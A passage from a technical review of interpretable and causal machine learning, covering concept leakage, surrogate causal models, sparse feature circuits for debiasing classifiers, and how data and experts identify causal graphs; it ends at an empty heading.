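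Graph edits also take more work. In a C²BM, the hypernetwork has learned weights for a particular set of parents, so a modeller who adds or removes a parent should retrain it. In a Causal CGM, a modeller can switch off an arrow immediately, but the equations were fitted with that arrow in place. Neither study tested a model after experts had revised its graph, as Russo and Toni's contesting loop requires.

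Some mistakes call for retraining the encoder rather than either kind of correction. In the coloured-digit experiment, the language model removed the arrow from colour to parity before the C²BM was trained. The model still failed when the colours changed, because the new colours also made the encoder misidentify the numbers. Accuracy reached about 90% only when De Felice and colleagues supplied the true numbers. The permanent remedy would be to retrain the encoder on digits in more varied colours.

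The list of concepts can also be flawed. A physician can't correct a concept that the model lacks, and a broad concept may be too crude to express her correction. In *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) describe a method that splits concepts such as "contains vegetables" into narrower ones such as "contains onions", so that users can make corrections at either level.

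### Information that escapes the graph

A graph of concepts limits the model only if each concept carries no information beyond its own meaning. Concepts often carry more, which researchers call concept leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. One of its concepts is tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for that.

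During training, the model can learn to encode the missing information in its probability for the grade. Suppose it gives high-grade tumours a probability of 0.91 when it detects signs of spread and 0.99 when it doesn't. Both values mean "high grade", so the concept looks accurate, but the next step can use the difference to distinguish the two groups of patients. If a physician changed 0.91 to 1 to confirm the grade, the next step would treat that as a sign that the cancer hasn't spread.

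Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with two scores based on mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The concepts-task score captures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the output than the true concepts do. The interconcept score does the same for what concepts reveal about one another. In their experiments, these scores were good predictors of how models responded to corrections. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both for four kinds of model:

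| Model | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Flat CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

Each figure comes from a single training run. The concept embedding model, whose blended embeddings Causal CGMs adopt, leaked almost twice as much as the flat CBM. The energy-based model has the lowest scores because it predicts the output from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low score doesn't show that the concepts control the prediction.

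The table includes no causal models, but other results suggest they leak. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) retested Causal CGMs on CelebA and found that, after corrections, they predicted the output more accurately than the true concept values allow. The extra accuracy must have come from something other than those values. Dominici and colleagues themselves removed up to 90% of the relevant concepts from a simulated dataset, and accuracy hardly fell. They count this as a strength, but it also means the model could predict almost as accurately without most of the concepts an expert would want to contest.

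C²BMs can also use information that bypasses the named concepts in their graph. When De Felice and colleagues removed concepts from Asia, the flat CBM's accuracy fell to 56.0%, while the C²BM stayed at 70.8%. They explain that the C²BM passes leftover information from the input through its embeddings, which set the weights in its equations. About 15 percentage points of accuracy in that test therefore depended on information that no named concept in the graph represents.

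Every equation in a structural causal model has a noise term for whatever the graph leaves out, and defenders of these designs can argue that the embedding plays this role. Two smokers may differ in their risk of bronchitis, and if the X-ray shows why, the model should use that information. This is reasonable as long as the embedding contains only such unmodeled factors. But nothing in the graph stops it from containing a concept that the expert has excluded. If she deletes the arrow from sex to a diagnosis, the encoder can still detect sex in the X-ray and adjust the weights accordingly. The blocking tests wouldn't reveal this, because they change a concept's value while leaving the image unchanged.

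Deleting an arrow can even make leakage worse. Parisini and colleagues list four main causes of leakage: too few concepts, representations that can hold too much information, too little emphasis on predicting the concepts correctly, and a final step that can't express the true relationship. An expert who wrongly deletes a real cause creates the last of these problems. Training can then reduce the model's error by passing the missing information through any remaining route.

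The most direct remedy is to turn each predicted concept into a yes or no before the model uses it, and to train the encoder separately from the rest. Parisini and colleagues argue that such "hard" models by definition can't leak, since 0.91 and 0.99 both become 1. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this approach as an improvised limit on the information that can pass. The approach also throws away the encoder's uncertainty, so a 51% chance of cancer counts as a definite yes.

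A CNPC partly prevents this leakage. It keeps the probabilities, but its encoder learns to predict only the concepts, so training doesn't encourage it to encode extra information about the output in them. Preventing leakage lowers accuracy when the concepts are incomplete, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that forcing a model to rely on its concepts alone can make its predictions much worse. In the biopsy example, it would be better to add a concept for whether the cancer has spread and to give the model a scan that shows it.

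If experts can't name everything that matters, the modeller can keep the extra information separate. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a model with an explicit side channel from the input to the output. The model is trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to keep it from relying too heavily on this channel. A physician could then compare predictions with and without the channel.

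Another option is to measure leakage before using the model. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes training one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, starting with the concepts least related to the output. If the classifier trained on predicted concepts performs better, those concepts contain extra information. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) offers a different measure, tested mainly on synthetic data. A hospital could also run a simpler check by comparing predictions for patients who have identical values for every concept. Any difference in those predictions must come from outside the concept values, and the physician can't challenge it by editing an arrow.

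## Editing the mechanisms of a network that is already trained

Masks, slope penalties and concept graphs all require a lender or hospital to retrain its network or build a new one. If it already has a network that predicts well, perhaps one that another company trained at great expense, it can instead recover a graph of what that network computes and remove only the parts that people reject.

Accuracy is the first reason to edit a trained network instead of replacing it with a more interpretable model. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono et al., 2024) compared an ordinary neural network for detecting fraud at an online retailer with a concept bottleneck model. When false alarms were limited to 5% of legitimate transactions, the ordinary network caught 63% of fraud and the bottleneck model caught 47%. The difference may be partly due to the training data, since the bottleneck model learned from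 460,000 uncertain cases while the ordinary network apparently had 4.8 million transactions. Even so, a lender that saw such a gap would have good reason to keep its network.

A recovered graph can also contain relationships that nobody thought to look for, whereas a list of concepts contains only what its writers anticipated. Some faults don't show up in the training data. Suppose that every X-ray of a sick patient comes from one hospital and every X-ray of a healthy patient from another. Both the disease and the hospital's scanner predict the label perfectly, so more training on the same data can't separate them. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, argue that a person who sees both signals inside the network can separate them by rejecting one.

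All of this depends on the graph describing what the network really does.

### Imitating a network through concepts

DiConStruct puts its graph in a separate model, called a surrogate, which receives the same transaction as the fraud network and is trained to reproduce its score. The surrogate calculates the score through a graph of concepts, such as "suspicious device" and "good customer history". Experts can draw this graph, or a causal discovery algorithm can propose one. The original network still makes the decisions, so adding the explanation does not reduce accuracy.

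The surrogate is a structural causal model (SCM). It first computes a noise term for each concept from the transaction, and then works through the graph from the top:

log-odds of concept = constant + log-odds of noise term + w₁ × log-odds of parent 1 + w₂ × log-odds of parent 2 + …

The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%. The fraud score has the same kind of equation without a noise term. To measure how much a concept matters for one transaction, the method sets it to a high or low value and recalculates the score. Suppose the score's only parent is "suspicious device", with a weight of 0.5, and the equation's constant is −1.39. If the device has an 80% chance of being suspicious, the fraud score is 33%. Lowering that chance to 20% reduces the score to 11%.

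To make the noise terms independent of one another, Moreira and colleagues train another network to tell real sets of noise terms from shuffled ones, and they penalise the surrogate when that network succeeds. If the terms remain dependent, something outside the graph probably affects several concepts.

### What a poor fit suggests about the graph

Moreira and colleagues propose that experts draw a graph, look at how well the surrogate fits, and revise. Fidelity is 100% minus the average gap between the surrogate's score and the original one. For concept accuracy, the modeller first sets a benchmark, the best accuracy she can reach. The rules are:

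| Result | What it suggests | What the experts should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity near 100%, concept accuracy at the benchmark, independent noise terms | The graph is adequate | Keep it |
| Low fidelity and low concept accuracy | The graph is fundamentally wrong, or important concepts are missing | Redraw it, or remove weak arrows and add parents to the score and the poorly predicted concepts |
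| High fidelity and concept accuracy, but dependent noise terms | The graph leaves out a common cause | Consider which concepts to add |

The rules don't cover cases where only fidelity or only concept accuracy is low. Low fidelity alone would suggest that the score is missing a parent, because the method assumes that the score's parents fully explain it. Low concept accuracy alone would suggest that the arrows between concepts are wrong or that the labels are unreliable.

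No expert drew a graph in the experiments. Fraud analysts labelled the concepts in 2,643 transactions, but the graphs came from three discovery algorithms. As a baseline, Moreira and colleagues used a trivial graph with an arrow from every concept to the score and none between concepts. They also tested the method on photographs of birds, where the original network had to recognise warblers. Each surrogate had either fixed weights or weights that varied from case to case. These are the fidelities on test data, without the penalty for dependent noise terms:

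| Source of graph | Birds, fixed weights | Birds, varying weights | Fraud, fixed weights | Fraud, varying weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC algorithm | 92.8% | 98.4% | 96.1% | 99.3% |
| ICA-LiNGAM | 93.9% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 99.4% |
| NOTEARS | 94.3% | 98.7% | 96.6% | 99.1% |
| Trivial graph | 93.8% | 98.6% | 96.4% | 99.4% |

The trivial graph did about as well as the others, so an expert can learn almost nothing about the arrows between concepts from high fidelity. The figures for varying weights are less impressive than they look, because the surrogates that did best had to reproduce the original network's score and also received that score as an input.

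The check on concept accuracy is also weak for the fraud data. All the surrogates for the neural network scored between 82.2% and 82.7%, close to the benchmark of 82.3%. But the analysts found each concept in only 11% to 24% of transactions, so a model that always predicted "absent" would also score about 82%. The benchmark model's AUC of 0.78 shows that it learned something about the concepts, but its accuracy hardly reflects this. An expert who followed the rules on this data could accept almost any graph that passed the noise test.

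### Matching outputs without matching mechanisms

A surrogate can reproduce a network's outputs perfectly and still compute them differently. Suppose the fraud network relies on whether a customer's phone is old, while the surrogate relies on "suspicious device", and the two have always coincided. Their scores will agree on every past transaction but diverge once fraudsters buy new phones.

A modeller could also compare them on altered inputs, but that isn't conclusive. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a causal graph that matches a network exactly on every masked version of one input. The graph gives a weight to each combination of input variables and adds up the weights of the combinations that are present.

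For example, a network might output 0.1 when a researcher masks both words of a phrase, 0.3 when she shows only the first, 0.2 when she shows only the second, and 0.9 when she shows both. The graph then has a starting value of 0.1, weights of 0.2 and 0.1 for the single words, and a weight of 0.5 for the pair. In all four cases, the starting value plus the weights that apply equals the network's output.

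Ren and colleagues conclude that the graph contains the same logic as the network. But the match can't show that the network has an internal step that combines the two words, because the arithmetic works for any function, including a table that lists the four outputs. A more informative finding is that 10 to 100 combinations were usually enough for a close approximation, which means the networks' behaviour was simpler than it had to be. They also state that their graph describes the mathematical relationship between input and output, not causes in the world.

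The difference between behaviour and mechanism matters when an expert wants to change the network. If she deletes an arrow from DiConStruct's graph, she changes only the surrogate, not the fraud network. Moreira and colleagues expect the explanations to reveal biases, which other methods would then have to remove. The retailer could make decisions with the edited surrogate instead, but it would then give up the network it wanted to keep.

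### Intervening on internal units

To edit the network itself, a researcher needs a graph of its internal computation. She can treat the network as a structural causal model (SCM), as McGrath and colleagues do, and intervene on any internal value. She replaces a value computed on one input with the value computed on another, as in interchange intervention training, but the weights stay fixed and the network doesn't have to match an expert's model.

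Marks and colleagues illustrate this with a language model choosing between "is" and "are". The researcher runs the model on "The teacher" and on "The teachers", and measures log P(are) − log P(is). She then repeats the first run with one internal value copied from the second. If the measure rises by 2, the odds of "are" over "is" have risen about sevenfold, so the copied value affects the choice of verb.

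Repeating this for every internal value would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects from slopes:

estimated effect = slope of the output × (copied value − original value)

One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all the values. The estimate can be poor if the slope changes between the two values, as it often does for the earliest layers. The researchers therefore average the slope at ten points between them, which takes longer but is more accurate.

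### Features instead of neurons

Single neurons are as hard for a person to judge as single pixels, because they often respond to several unrelated things. Marks and colleagues replace them with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite the values in a layer as a sum:

layer's values = f₁ × direction 1 + f₂ × direction 2 + … + constant + error

For any text, only a few of the strengths f₁, f₂ and so on are above zero. A person labels a feature by looking at the passages where it is strongest and at the words it makes more likely. The error is whatever the features leave out.

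The researchers add the features and errors to the network's causal graph, keep those whose estimated effects exceed a threshold, and select the arrows between them in a similar way. They call the result a sparse feature circuit. Such a circuit can reveal mechanisms that nobody had predicted. For example, in one circuit for continuing sequences of numbers, some features detected succession in general, while others located the number that had followed the same letter earlier in the text.

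To test a circuit, the researchers replace everything outside it with average values and see how much of the network's performance survives:

faithfulness = (performance with the circuit − performance with nothing) / (full performance − performance with nothing)

"Nothing" means that every feature has its average value. The test task was subject-verb agreement. In Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, about 100 features and errors accounted for most of the performance. In Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, it took about 500. With circuits made of neurons, it took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and about 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B to account for half of the performance.

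This comparison makes the features look better than they are, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, because each error term can contain a lot of unexplained information. Performance collapsed without the error terms in the network's main pathway between layers. The researchers also excluded the first third of each circuit from the test, because early features respond to particular words that the test sentences didn't contain.

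A graph that a person can read in full is much less complete. For their case study, Marks and colleagues chose circuits small enough to label by hand, with 86 variables in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Both had a faithfulness of 0.21, so someone who approved every feature in one of them would have reviewed features that account for about a fifth of the model's performance.

### Removing gender from a classifier of occupations

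The editing procedure, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. The researcher computes a circuit for the classifier's predictions.
2. A person inspects each feature and decides whether it is relevant to the task.
3. The researcher sets the irrelevant features to zero.
4. She can then retrain the last step of the classifier on the original data.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every answer right by detecting gender. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The researchers themselves inspected the features and rejected 55 of 67 in the Pythia circuit and 43 of 46 in the Gemma circuit, including some that promoted words associated with women.

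In these results, the gender columns show how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal:

| Classifier | Pythia, occupation | Pythia, gender | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, occupation | Gemma, gender | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
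| Rejected features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| Rejected features removed, last step retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

The edited and retrained classifiers did almost as well as classifiers trained on balanced data, even though the researchers corrected them without using any biographies of male nurses or female professors. Removing random features had no effect, so the gain came from the choice of which features to remove.

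In Gemma, though, removal alone damaged the classifier so much that it got only half of the worst group right. Retraining the last step repaired this without bringing back the bias. But the circuit described the classifier before retraining, and only three of its features had been kept after inspection. The retrained classifier probably uses other features that nobody has judged. A careful editor would compute a new circuit and inspect it too.

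### Deleting the words instead

The experiment may have been too easy, because *Bias in Bios*, the dataset of biographies, is full of gendered words such as "she" and "Mr". An online critique, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, reports that targeting those words directly, by removing just ten Pythia features from the stage where the model first reads each word, gave an accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 88.5% for removing all 55. Removing the other 45 gave 84%, but accuracy on the worst group fell to 58.5%.

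The critique also reports a method that needs no features: deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training texts, then training a simple classifier on values from an early layer of the model. The classifier reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. With values from the later layer that Marks and colleagues used, accuracy was 86.5%. So the SHIFT experiment shows that the method can remove the influence of gendered words, but it is weak evidence that SHIFT could remove an idea that a text expresses less directly.

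SHIFT does have one advantage over deleting words. Its list of features might alert an editor to a bias she hadn't suspected, whereas she can delete the right words only if she already knows what the problem is. The biography experiment couldn't properly test this advantage because the researchers had built the bias into the data themselves.

*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes an automated version of SHIFT and applies it to product reviews as well as biographies. It scores removal by the share of the gap it closes between the original classifier and one trained on balanced data. In the original SHIFT experiment, removal without retraining closed 86% of this gap in Pythia but only 30% in Gemma, so the biography task isn't trivial for every network, even if a simpler method solves it.

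### Wrong labels and missing features

An editor who mislabels a feature can remove something the network needs. For example, a feature that responds to "ward" and "patient" in women's biographies might look like a gender feature when it represents nursing. Marks and colleagues concede that labels may differ across annotators and tasks.

The researchers seem to have chosen well which features to remove in their experiment. For comparison, they used the balanced data to find the features that contributed most to detecting gender, and removed the same number of those. In Pythia, accuracy on occupation was 88.5% with either set removed. In Gemma, it was 80.8% with the features found from the balanced data removed and 76.0% with the researchers' own choices removed. *SAEBench* also reports that human raters and language models found that automatically selected features matched their target concepts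 well.

Recognising gender in a biography takes no special training, however. It is harder to tell whether a feature in a medical model represents a symptom or the way one hospital writes its notes, so physicians would have to judge such features. Crowdworkers recruited by Marks and colleagues rated features as easier to interpret than neurons, but a feature can be easy to interpret and still have the wrong label. A useful test would compare the physicians' labels with one another and with what happens when researchers remove the features.

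Part of the signal for gender may be in the error terms, which have no labels. A person can't inspect that part, and removing the labelled features leaves it in place. Little of it can have remained in the biography experiment, because the edited classifiers' answers matched gender only slightly more often than chance. That check requires some labelled examples of the bias, which SHIFT is supposed to make unnecessary.

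Disabling a neuron that mixes wanted and unwanted signals can remove both. When the researchers used the balanced data to pick the neurons that mattered most for gender and disabled them, Gemma's accuracy on occupation fell slightly, to 65.1%, and its accuracy on the worst group fell to 5.6%. Those neurons were also useful for recognising occupations. Features can also mix signals if the autoencoder hasn't separated two ideas cleanly.

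### Later layers that compensate

Removing a part may also have less effect than the graph predicts, because later layers can make up for the loss. McGrath and colleagues measured the direct and total effects of each layer in a language model. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output pushes the model towards its answer. The total effect is how much the answer changes when they replace that output with values from other prompts and rerun every later layer. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although they had expected it to be at least as large because disabling a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

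In one example, when the researchers disabled attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. Some late layers normally make the model's most likely word less likely, and they did this less when the word had less support. The developers had not trained the model with dropout, which might have taught it to cope with disabled layers.

Suppose a layer adds 2 points to the score for the word "baseball", but later layers make up 1.4 points when a researcher disables it. Its total effect is then only 0.6. A circuit that includes only layers with a total effect of at least 1 would omit this layer, even though it supplies most of the support for the answer in normal use. An editor who removed the layer would also leave most of its influence in place, because later layers would compensate.

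McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether the later layers only restored the effect on the answer or also rebuilt the missing information. This matters to an expert who wants a network to stop using certain information, because the network could use the rebuilt information in place of what she removed.

The biography experiment suggests that editors can overcome this in simple cases. Marks and colleagues removed dozens of features from several layers at once, which left later layers with less information to use, and the predictions almost stopped depending on gender. McGrath and colleagues, by contrast, disabled single layers in a much larger model while it recalled facts. The effects of removing features one at a time don't reliably add up to the effect of removing them together, so an editor has to test the network after each set of removals.

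### Testing recovered graphs against known ones

A good faithfulness score doesn't prove that a circuit has the right arrows, and nobody knows the right arrows for an ordinary language model. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests its method, CircuitLasso, on InterpBench, a benchmark with known circuits. Across 16 synthetic cases and one realistic language task, CircuitLasso recovered the circuits about as accurately as two methods based on estimated interventions, and it took much less computing time.

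CircuitLasso estimates the connections inside a network without intervening on it. It runs the network on many inputs, records the internal values, and predicts each value from those in earlier layers with a linear regression that sets weak connections to zero. It resembles NOTEARS but needs no penalty on cycles, because information in the network only flows from earlier layers to later ones. This makes it practical for the very large numbers of features that sparse autoencoders produce.

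Regression on recorded values is fast, but it can make correlation look like influence. Two features can appear connected because both depend on a third that the autoencoder missed, just as bronchitis and lung cancer are correlated because smoking can cause both. Yin and colleagues present their graph as a map of the strongest dependencies, not as a measurement of causal effects. They also note that their method lacks the guarantees of faithfulness offered by methods that search directly for a circuit that preserves the network's behaviour. They leave a comparison to future work.

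A researcher can check a doubtful arrow by intervening inside a network, which she cannot do in a hospital's records. She could use a fast method to propose a graph, ask the expert which arrows look wrong, and test only those by changing the feature at the start of each arrow and seeing whether the feature at the end changes too.

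## Whether data and experts can identify the right graph

Unlike a researcher studying a network's internal values, a lender can't test an arrow by intervening, because it can't give an applicant five more years of education to see whether her income rises. It has to rely on records, people who know the subject, or both. If these lead to the wrong graph, a mask will enforce it as strictly as the right one.

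### Opposite arrows that fit the same data

Suppose that education (E) and income (I) have a correlation of 0.6, and that the modeller has rescaled both to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In one model, education affects income:

- E = u₁, where u₁ has a variance of 1
- I = 0.6E + u₂, where u₂ has a variance of 0.64

In the other, income affects education:

- I = v₁, where v₁ has a variance of 1
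- E = 0.6I + v₂, where v₂ has a variance of 0.64

In the first model, the variance of income is 0.6² × 1 + 0.64 = 1, and its covariance with education is 0.6. The second model gives the same figures. If all the noise terms are normally distributed (Gaussian), the means, variances and covariance determine the distribution of the data, so no sample, however large, could distinguish the models. They differ only in their predictions about interventions. Raising everyone's education by one standard deviation raises average income by 0.6 standard deviations in the first model and leaves it unchanged in the second.

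Russo and Toni's extraction rule draws an arrow in the direction with the larger weights. Here it would produce a tie, since 0.6 is the best weight in both directions. With more variables the two weights usually differ, but the difference need not reflect causation. If the modeller predicted each standardised variable from all the others by ordinary linear regression, the rule would point the arrow at whichever variable of the pair was harder to predict, which could be either the cause or the effect. Russo and Toni's network is non-linear and its training includes penalties, so it won't follow this pattern exactly, but it has no better source of information about direction.

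Extra assumptions can help an algorithm choose between graphs that fit the data equally well. ICA-LiNGAM, one of the algorithms that supplied graphs for DiConStruct, assumes that effects are linear and that the noise is not normally distributed. Suppose that education affects income and the noise is uniform. If an algorithm models education as a linear function of income, the error still depends on income, which shows that the arrow points the wrong way. But if the true effects aren't linear, the same test can pick the wrong direction, and a lender may be unable to check whether the assumptions hold.

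### What an equivalence class leaves open

Without such assumptions, an algorithm can recover at most an equivalence class, the set of all DAGs that imply the same independences, even from unlimited data. Two DAGs belong to the same class if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders. A collider is a variable with arrows from two others that have no arrow between them, such as an abnormal X-ray that either of two unrelated diseases can cause.

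The full Asia model has two colliders. Tuberculosis and lung cancer both point to a variable called "tuberculosis or cancer", which records whether the patient has at least one of them. That variable and bronchitis both point to breathlessness. The colliders fix the directions of four of the model's eight arrows. They also fix the direction of a fifth, from "tuberculosis or cancer" to the X-ray result, because reversing it would create a new collider.

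The directions of the other three arrows remain undetermined. These arrows run from a visit to Asia to tuberculosis, from smoking to lung cancer, and from smoking to bronchitis. The class allows any combination of directions except one in which both lung cancer and bronchitis cause smoking, since that would make smoking a collider. This leaves six DAGs, including some in which lung cancer causes smoking.

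A physician could eliminate those graphs in a few seconds. Researchers want to combine data with expertise because an expert may find it easy to settle the arrows that the data leave open. A graph that marked those arrows would help the physician, but Russo and Toni's extracted graph gives every arrow a direction and doesn't show which arrows the data support. She also can't rely on predictive fit to choose between graphs. In the DiConStruct experiments, a trivial graph with no arrows between concepts fitted about as well as the others.

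With limited data, even the equivalence class is uncertain. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, Tench and Demeester (2026) ran eight discovery algorithms on each dataset because no algorithm consistently beats the others on real data. The algorithms often return different graphs from the same table, so if a lender runs only one, the graph may depend on a choice of algorithm that the expert never sees.

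### Causes that nobody recorded

Most discovery algorithms assume that the data include every common cause of the recorded variables. Suppose a hospital has records of bronchitis and lung cancer but not of smoking. The two diseases are correlated because smoking can cause both. A DAG of the two diseases can explain this correlation only with an arrow between them, and an arrow in either direction would be false. A graph with no arrow would be causally right but conflict with the data.

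Some algorithms can represent a hidden cause shared by two variables, which FCI does with a two-headed arrow. Of the eight algorithms Tench and Demeester tested, only FCI could get a perfect score on data with hidden causes.

An expert may be better able than an algorithm to notice a hidden cause, because she knows what the records leave out. But Russo and Toni's partial graphs have no symbol for a hidden cause, so a physician who suspects one must either permit a false arrow or remove a useful predictor. The better choice depends on whether the hospital wants to predict cancer or prevent it.

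### A clue that simulations give away

Since nobody knows the true graph for most real data, researchers usually test discovery algorithms on simulated data. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald showed in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) that the variables' variances in the usual simulations can reveal their causal order. Suppose each variable in a chain equals the one before it plus noise with variance 1. The first variable has a variance of 1, the second 2 and the third 3, so sorting them by variance recovers the causal order.

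The researchers built a deliberately simple method on this principle. It sorts the variables by variance, predicts each from the ones before it, and drops weak connections. On raw simulated data, it rivalled NOTEARS and similar algorithms, which did much worse once the researchers standardised the variables. Those algorithms had therefore relied on the order of the variances matching the causal order. Real data can't be expected to show this pattern, because changing a variable's units changes its variance but not its causal relationships.

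Russo and Toni standardised their simulated variables, which removes this clue but may leave others. In *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order in Additive Noise Models* (2023), Reisach and colleagues found that the share of a variable's variation explained by the other variables also tends to rise along the causal order in common simulations. Standardising doesn't change that share. The recovery scores may therefore be less conservative than Russo and Toni believe, although their method doesn't sort variables by this share.

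### How far people agree about causes

If the data can't determine the graph, the result depends on whom the modeller asks. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Learning Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, recruited 20 people as expert informants and asked them about pairs of variables in the Asia model. Participants received a description of each variable but did not see the graph. For each pair, they scored how strongly they believed in a causal relationship.

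The answers varied widely. Some participants gave extreme scores to almost every question, while others used the whole range. Participants broadly agreed on some questions and were divided on others. The plots may understate the disagreement because Lin and colleagues show the scores without their signs, so two people who were equally sure of opposite directions would appear to agree.

The study does not report how accurate the 20 people were when their answers were pooled, so it can't show that a group does better than its members. Lin and colleagues tested pooling only with five simulated experts, one good, three moderate and one poor. On a patient-monitoring model with 37 variables, averaging the experts' comparisons roughly recovered the causal order after 20 to 100 comparisons. Giving more weight to the more accurate experts worked better. In practice, a modeller would have to estimate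 who was accurate, for instance by asking some questions with known answers.

Pooling experts' judgments helps when their mistakes cancel out. If five experts each have a 70% chance of being right about an arrow, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 84% of the time. But if they all learned the same mistaken theory, asking five is no better than asking one. Physicians, for example, long attributed stomach ulcers mainly to stress, and polling more of them would not have revealed the role of bacterial infection.

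Agreement is therefore weak evidence by itself. *Efficient Crowd Exploration of Large Networks* (2018) describes an experiment in which online workers judged single pairs of terms and reached a strong consensus, for example, that intelligence causes foresight. The researchers also included randomly matched terms, which were unlikely to be causally related, to see how often workers would accept a link anyway. A lender could check its analysts the same way by adding some implausible arrows to the graph it asks them to review.

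Specialists can also disagree substantially when a real decision depends on their causal assumptions. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams used the same data to study whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams had to decide which other variables to adjust for, which requires some view of what causes what, although they did not draw causal graphs. They chose 21 different combinations. Their estimates of the odds ratio ranged from 0.89, meaning slightly lower odds of a red card for players with darker skin, to 2.93, meaning almost three times the odds. This spread reflects differences in statistical method as well as in causal assumptions.

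### When two experts' models can be merged

Averaging experts' answers arrow by arrow can produce a graph that none of them would accept. One analyst might believe that occupation affects weekly hours and another that weekly hours affect occupation, and the rest of their graphs might differ too. A graph that takes some arrows from each could contain a cycle or combine explanations that don't make sense together.

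In *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern instead ask when two whole models are compatible. Suppose one physician's model has an arrow from smoking to breathlessness and omits bronchitis, while another's has arrows from smoking to bronchitis and from bronchitis to breathlessness. The second model may describe the same effect in more detail. If the two models agree about how smoking affects breathlessness, the modeller can merge them by keeping the more detailed account.

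Suppose that both physicians include bronchitis, but only the first thinks that smoking also affects breathlessness directly. They disagree about what would happen if someone smoked more while their bronchitis stayed the same. Neither model is a more detailed version of the other, so the modeller can't merge them without overruling one of the physicians. For such cases, Alrajeh and colleagues propose considering the sets of models that can be merged and weighting them by the decision-maker's confidence in the experts. They also show how to split models into parts, since experts who disagree about one part may agree about the rest.

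This approach preserves disagreements that averaging would hide, but experts have to supply equations as well as arrows, and someone has to decide how much to trust each expert. Russo and Toni's method would need a similar rule for weighing experts whenever its panel remained divided.

### Choosing the most informative question

An analyst with time for only 40 questions should ask about arrows that the data haven't settled. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg, 2026) describes a method that chooses each question and treats the answer as evidence that may be wrong. It starts with a set of candidate DAGs sampled by a discovery algorithm. Each question is about a pair of variables, and the expert can answer that A directly affects B, that B directly affects A, or that neither directly affects the other.

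After each answer, the method multiplies the weight of every candidate by the probability that the expert would give that answer if the candidate were true. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the current beliefs about occupation and weekly hours are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The analyst is right 80% of the time, and her mistakes are split evenly between the two wrong answers. She says that occupation affects weekly hours:

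| Possibility | Belief before | Chance of her answer | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation → weekly hours | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Weekly hours → occupation | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| No direct arrow | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.38, and 0.32 divided by 0.38 is 0.84. If a second, equally reliable analyst independently agrees, the belief rises to 0.98. If she instead names the opposite arrow, the two directions are tied again, at 0.48 each. In Russo and Toni's contesting method, by contrast, a single objection removes an arrow completely.

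Bonilla and colleagues use a more flexible model of the expert than a fixed 80%. They assume she is more likely to notice a direct effect if it is strong. Each answer also changes the probabilities of arrows between other pairs of variables, because the method reweights whole graphs. If most candidate graphs with an arrow from occupation to weekly hours also have one from education to occupation, an answer supporting the first arrow raises the probability of both.

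To choose a question, the method estimates how much the answer would reduce uncertainty about the graph:

expected gain = uncertainty about her answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the true graph were known

The second term represents her unreliability. In the example, the expected gain is about 0.63 bits (a fair coin toss gives one bit). For a pair with beliefs of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, it is only 0.19 bits, so the method would ask about occupation and weekly hours first. If the expert could only guess about a pair, the gain would be zero however uncertain the arrow was.

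### What targeted questions achieved

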